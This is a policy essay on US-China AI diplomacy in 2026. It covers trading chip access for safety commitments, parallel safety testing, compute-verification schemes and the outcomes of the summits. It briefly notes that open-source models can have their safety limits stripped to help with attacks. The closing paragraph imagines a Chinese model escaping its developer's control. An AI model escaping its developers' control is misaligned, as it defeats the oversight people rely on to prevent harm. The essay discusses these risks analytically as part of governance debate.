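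MacCarthy and Schonander describe the most concrete version of such a trade, in which the United States sells China more powerful chips and China restrains its open-source models, but they reject it. Anyone can download an open-source model and alter it without the developer's knowledge, for instance by removing the limits that stop it from helping with an attack. Almost all Chinese models are open source. Outsiders could check a promise to stop publishing the most dangerous ones fairly easily, because anyone can see what a company has published. But Beijing would give up a lot by making that promise, since Chinese developers use open-source models to spread their technology at home and abroad.

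McGuire rejects any trade of chips for safety commitments. He argues that Washington would be giving China the means to catch up, and would then have to hope that Beijing kept its promises and did not use its new capabilities against the United States. He also thinks that nobody could verify an agreement limiting Chinese AI. The chips would stay in China even if the promises failed, which supports his argument. A defender of Mallaby's idea could answer that Washington should start with promises it can check, such as one on publication, and release the chips in instalments. And if Washington is going to sell a chip anyway, as it did with the H200, getting a modest safety promise in return is better than getting nothing.

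Mallaby's reasoning has a weakness. If the controls hardly slow China, the United States loses little by easing them, but Beijing will not concede much in return. The trade works only if Beijing values the chips more than what it would give up by keeping its promises. McGuire, who opposes the trade, provides the best evidence that it might. He writes that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the American controls the biggest constraint on China's AI development.

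### Talking about safety while tightening the controls

Shortly before the Beijing summit, McGuire proposed a dialogue that covers only safety, combined with tighter chip controls. He thinks Beijing will not accept real limits on its AI while it believes it can catch up. He put China about eight months behind and expected it to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. But Chinese developers could still buy American chips, rent them abroad, smuggle them, or make their own with American tools. He thinks the gap could grow to 18 or 24 months if Washington closed all these routes.

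McGuire writes that the hacking ability of AI models doubles every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind has a quarter of its rival's ability, and a model 24 months behind has one sixty-fourth. He argues that if the United States had a 24-month lead, Beijing would fear American models enough to negotiate seriously, and would keep its promises because it would expect Washington to use those models to detect and punish cheating.

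The plan works by making China's no-deal outcome worse. Suppose a pact limiting both countries' models would leave the United States 2 points better off than today and China 1 point worse off. Beijing would refuse. If tighter controls would leave China 4 points worse off without a pact, Beijing would do better to sign. But the same controls also improve the American no-deal outcome by widening the American lead. Washington would still sign if the wider lead were worth 1 point to the United States, but not if it were worth 3. McGuire imagines a bargain that includes "modest constraints" on American models, but a country two years ahead might refuse even those.

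McGuire also considers a third route, waiting for a disaster. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened American and Soviet leaders so much that they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests the following year. He writes that Chinese leaders have no such memory and that relying on an AI catastrophe to give them one would be reckless.

Anthropic supports tighter controls for a different reason. In a policy memo of May 2026, summarised by Domino Theory, the company argued that if Chinese models caught up, developers in both countries would rush out their products and spend less time making them safe, and both governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to profit from the policy it recommends. The company also assumes that the main pressure on American companies comes from China. In her Bloomberg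 column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) suggests that the fiercest pressure on them comes from one another. If she is right, a wider lead over China would not slow them much.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, objected that Anthropic had not explained how safety talks would survive tighter controls. He wrote that publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes would "make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". McGuire replies that even escalating the controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. Bessent went further in May, crediting the American lead with making the talks possible. He told CNBC that the discussions would be different if China were that far ahead. None of them had much evidence at the time, because the talks had not yet begun.

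### Keeping chips out of the safety talks

Thorbecke wants Washington and Beijing to keep their AI talks separate from the rest of their economic contest. "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips", she wrote in September 2026. She wants each government to learn enough about what the other fears, and how it is responding, that neither can use suspicion as an excuse to move recklessly fast. She does not ask Washington to trust Beijing or to negotiate a package.

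Beijing also worries that Washington will use safety as another reason to hold China back. Thorbecke cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that safety talks could become one more attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July 2026 Xi said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". American officials have repeatedly justified chip restrictions on security grounds, so Chinese officials have some reason to be wary when the same people propose safety rules.

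MacCarthy and Schonander set out what insulated talks would cover. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test for a short list of dangers:

- models that help with cyberattacks;
- models that make it easier to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- models whose mistakes could do catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

Neither government would give anything up in return for the other's cooperation. Any talks on export controls would take place separately. American officials would not press China to abandon open-source models, because Beijing would see that as a disguised attempt to weaken its AI industry. They would also keep Chinese access to models such as Mythos off the agenda.

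Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He expects each government to make its models safer for its own security, whatever the other does. They could still share some methods. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks Washington would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. The United States could also learn from China, which has spent four years building a system for registering and testing models.

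Sheehan would not trade chips for more safety work from China, and would walk away if Chinese officials wanted only that kind of deal. Developers have to keep solving new safety problems as their models change, and he thinks they will fail if their government is only making a half-hearted concession to another country. For example, if Beijing ordered companies to file test reports to earn H200 licences, a company could fill in every form without looking hard for dangers, and American officials would struggle to tell.

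Sheehan's approach of parallel action needs no enforcement, since neither government gains by abandoning a safeguard it wants for itself. But it achieves only what each government already wants to do. Both would lose if terrorists got hold of a dangerous model, so both have reason to test for that risk. Either may also think it gains by rushing a powerful military system into use, in which case self-interest makes the danger worse. Sheehan accepts that parallel action may not be enough, and he treats binding agreements as a possible bonus.

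Self-interest has produced mixed results on AI safety in China so far. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year.

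A government that keeps chips out of the safety talks also gives up whatever concessions it could have gotten in exchange for them. MacCarthy and Schonander would answer that the two governments first need a basic level of trust, which only regular contact can restore. They accept that the dialogue might eventually cover limits on releasing dangerous models. Keeping chips out also requires Beijing to agree, and its delegates did not do so in Geneva.

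### Making access depend on safeguards

Other writers would use chip access as the reward for joining a system of AI safety rules. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed such a system in his 2024 essay "Chips for Peace". The title recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Under O'Keefe's proposal, member countries would regulate the most powerful AI at home, share its benefits, and use chip controls to stop non-members from undercutting them.

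Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, worked out a similar idea in more detail. His Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an International AI Agency would check that countries met its conditions, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. A country would earn access in stages:

1. It requires developers to notify the government before any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. The threshold in several laws and drafts of the time was 10²⁶ operations. Later, regulators could demand a risk assessment and refuse permission.
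2. It makes developers protect their models from theft and opens large data centres to audits. By one method, an auditor sends a cryptographic question to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with a training run that nobody declared.
3. It lets independent testers examine finished models, and regulators decide whether developers may release them.
4. The international agency checks these rules and certifies the country.
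5. The certified country may import the most advanced chips. A registry records an identity number for each chip, and auditors check at random who has it.

Countries would need a certificate to import the chips, so one that stopped enforcing its rules would lose access to new ones. A certified country's government could also stop a company that broke the rules from accumulating enough chips for a large training run, which would penalize that company before the whole country lost access.

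An import ban would not disable the chips a country already has. Belfield proposes hardware features such as location tracking, which would show auditors if someone moved a chip. Engineers could go further and design chips that stop working unless the seller renews a digital licence. Beijing would be unlikely to accept such chips, since its regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20.

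The scheme depends on a steady supply of chips. Under the enforcement condition described earlier, Beijing keeps a promise only if the future losses from breaking it outweigh the immediate gain. Suppose a secret training run is worth 5 to Beijing and each year's supply of chips is worth 3. If Beijing multiplies a loss by 0.8 for each year of delay, losing the supply for good is a total loss of 3 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 12, so it keeps the promise. If Washington delivers all the chips at once, Beijing has no supply left to lose, and it cheats. It also cheats if Chinese factories improve so much that a year's supply of American chips is worth only 1, because the loss then falls to 4.

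Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if developers no longer needed so much compute. By 2026 Chinese developers were making up for part of their compute shortage by training models on the output of stronger ones, which the Secure Chips Agreement would not prevent. But the AI chip industry is unusually easy to supervise. Belfield notes that one to three companies control many steps in making the chips, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

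Washington would also have to meet the conditions itself. When Belfield wrote, a Biden executive order required American developers to report large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2026, Trump issued an order that set up a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. Beijing could fairly ask why Chinese developers should submit to compulsory inspections if American ones did not.

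Supporters could reply that the scheme should begin with friendly countries. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, has already promised to align its security rules with American ones to get chips. Belfield's related plan for a joint AI project by the United States and its allies left agreements with adversaries until the last phase. He expected such institutions to take years or decades to build, so they would do little about Chinese models in the meantime.

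### Whether the leverage can be spent only once

Mallaby's trade and the Secure Chips Agreement both depend on Washington still having chip access to offer. Trump has wanted China to buy more from American farmers. If he gave Beijing the chips in return for soybean purchases, the argument goes, he could not offer the same access again for a safety commitment, because Beijing would not make concessions for something it already had. People who want to use chips to secure safety commitments therefore have a reason to oppose trading them for anything else, even in deals that would otherwise benefit the United States.

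The argument holds for a licence that is in force. In the earlier formula, Beijing accepts an exchange only if p, the chance that it gets the chips after making its concession, exceeds r, the chance that it gets them anyway, by more than one half. While companies can already buy the chips, r is close to 1, so no safety concession is worth making for Beijing.

But Washington can revoke the licence and offer it again. Suppose that this lowers r to 0.1. Beijing bought soybeans in return for access and then lost it, so it might put p at only 0.55. The gap is 0.45, and Beijing refuses. If the soybean deal had covered a single year, Washington could have let the licence expire without breaking its word. With p at 0.8, the gap would be 0.7 and Beijing would accept. A licence with an end date can therefore be used in more than one bargain, as long as each government keeps to the date.

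Revoking a licence does not bring back chips Nvidia has already delivered, so the order in which Washington makes deals matters. Suppose the first 100,000 chips are worth 6 to China, the next 100,000 are worth 4 and the third 100,000 are worth 2, because Chinese companies first use chips where they need them most. Suppose also that Beijing would make a safety commitment only in return for chips worth more than 3. Beijing would accept the first batch in return for the commitment, but if Washington had already sold two batches for soybeans, Beijing would refuse the same deal for the third.

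The loss is not permanent. McGuire writes that the compute needed to build and run a leading model is growing exponentially, so a stock of old chips soon covers less of it. Each new generation also gives Washington something it has not yet sold. Washington can use its leverage more than once, but if it waits for the perfect safety agreement, Huawei may have made the offer worth little by then.

Neither government has announced a deal exchanging chips for farm goods. Washington has lost more leverage by giving access away, first with the H200 licences and, until November 2026, with compute rented abroad. Blackwell chips have not been sold to China, but the OVERWATCH Act would stop the President from offering them in exchange for safety commitments as well.

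Rented compute would suit a safety agreement better than chips, because a data centre can cut off a customer the same day. Under the November rule, BIS could license a data centre on condition that outside experts test the models Chinese customers train there. Beijing might forbid its companies to accept such terms, as it restricted their purchases of the H200.

The US government could treat access to American models in the same way. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and a related model, Claude Fable 5. It later lifted the restriction on Fable 5, but Mythos 5 remains limited to approved American users. Chinese institutions might want such models to find weaknesses in their own software. Triolo calls giving them access "politically radioactive", but Washington could withdraw that access at any time, which it cannot do with a delivered chip.

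### What the summits agreed on AI

The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi announced in May began within their trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York on 20 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, and the same teams discussed tariffs and AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent called it a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI", Mueller reported in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026). China's commerce ministry spokesman described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

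At the Washington summit, the leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (People's Daily Online, 2026) lists both alongside the $30 billion tariff reduction, cooperation against drugs and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The White House fact sheet called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other.

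Two months later, on 17 November, the session promised for that month had not yet taken place, and public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days after that report. Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The leaders disagreed in Shenzhen about rules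 for AI in general, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

| Meeting | Result on AI | Chips at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks stalled | Chinese diplomats objected to the controls |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold a dialogue | Greer said the two sides had not discussed the controls |
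| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Chinese customs was blocking H200s; Xi wanted looser American limits |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | New American restrictions took effect the same day |

### Progress on AI while chips stayed in dispute

These results are evidence against the strongest form of Triolo's warning, and against any claim that Beijing will talk about AI safety only if Washington eases the controls. According to Bessent, Xi agreed to the statement on military AI two days after China's foreign ministry had condemned the November chip rule. Ng reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved at that meeting.

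The two governments have moved faster than some supporters of modest talks expected. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought a crisis mechanism like the one Triolo favoured was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed on an incident channel, although without the "red lines" on dangerous uses that Triolo had wanted. McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which both countries would give up advantages from AI. The Shenzhen agreement appears to go further, but nobody has defined a "major" military action or said how much a human must do to be "involved".

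So far, these steps have required little of either government. Xi had called for human control of AI in July, so the Shenzhen agreement largely repeated his own position. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits any model or provides for inspections. McGuire expected China to refuse meaningful constraints, and it has not yet accepted one. Mallaby's argument also remains plausible, because Beijing may be willing to talk without getting anything in return but want chips in exchange for a burdensome commitment.

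The governments have not really separated the two subjects either. The same officials handle trade and AI, and China describes the first session of the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks. On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to continue the dialogue, which he called integral to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. If Beijing decided the chip rules were unfair, it could suspend the AI talks, as it suspended climate and nuclear talks over Taiwan.

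Beijing has had good reasons to wait. McGuire himself writes that China had long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, so breaking it off would have hurt China too. Beijing also has the trade truce and the Miami meeting to protect. Not all Chinese commentators see new American restrictions as a disaster. Before the Washington summit, Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among them that tighter curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

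The incident channel could bring the dispute over chips back into the safety talks even if both governments want to keep it out. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control on servers with smuggled Blackwell chips, an honest warning to Washington might reveal where the servers were, and BIS could then add the company to its blacklist. A Chinese official who expected that would have a reason to delay the warning or leave out details. Washington could reduce the problem by promising not to use anything it learned through the channel to enforce export controls, but it would then have to ignore some smuggling it knew about.
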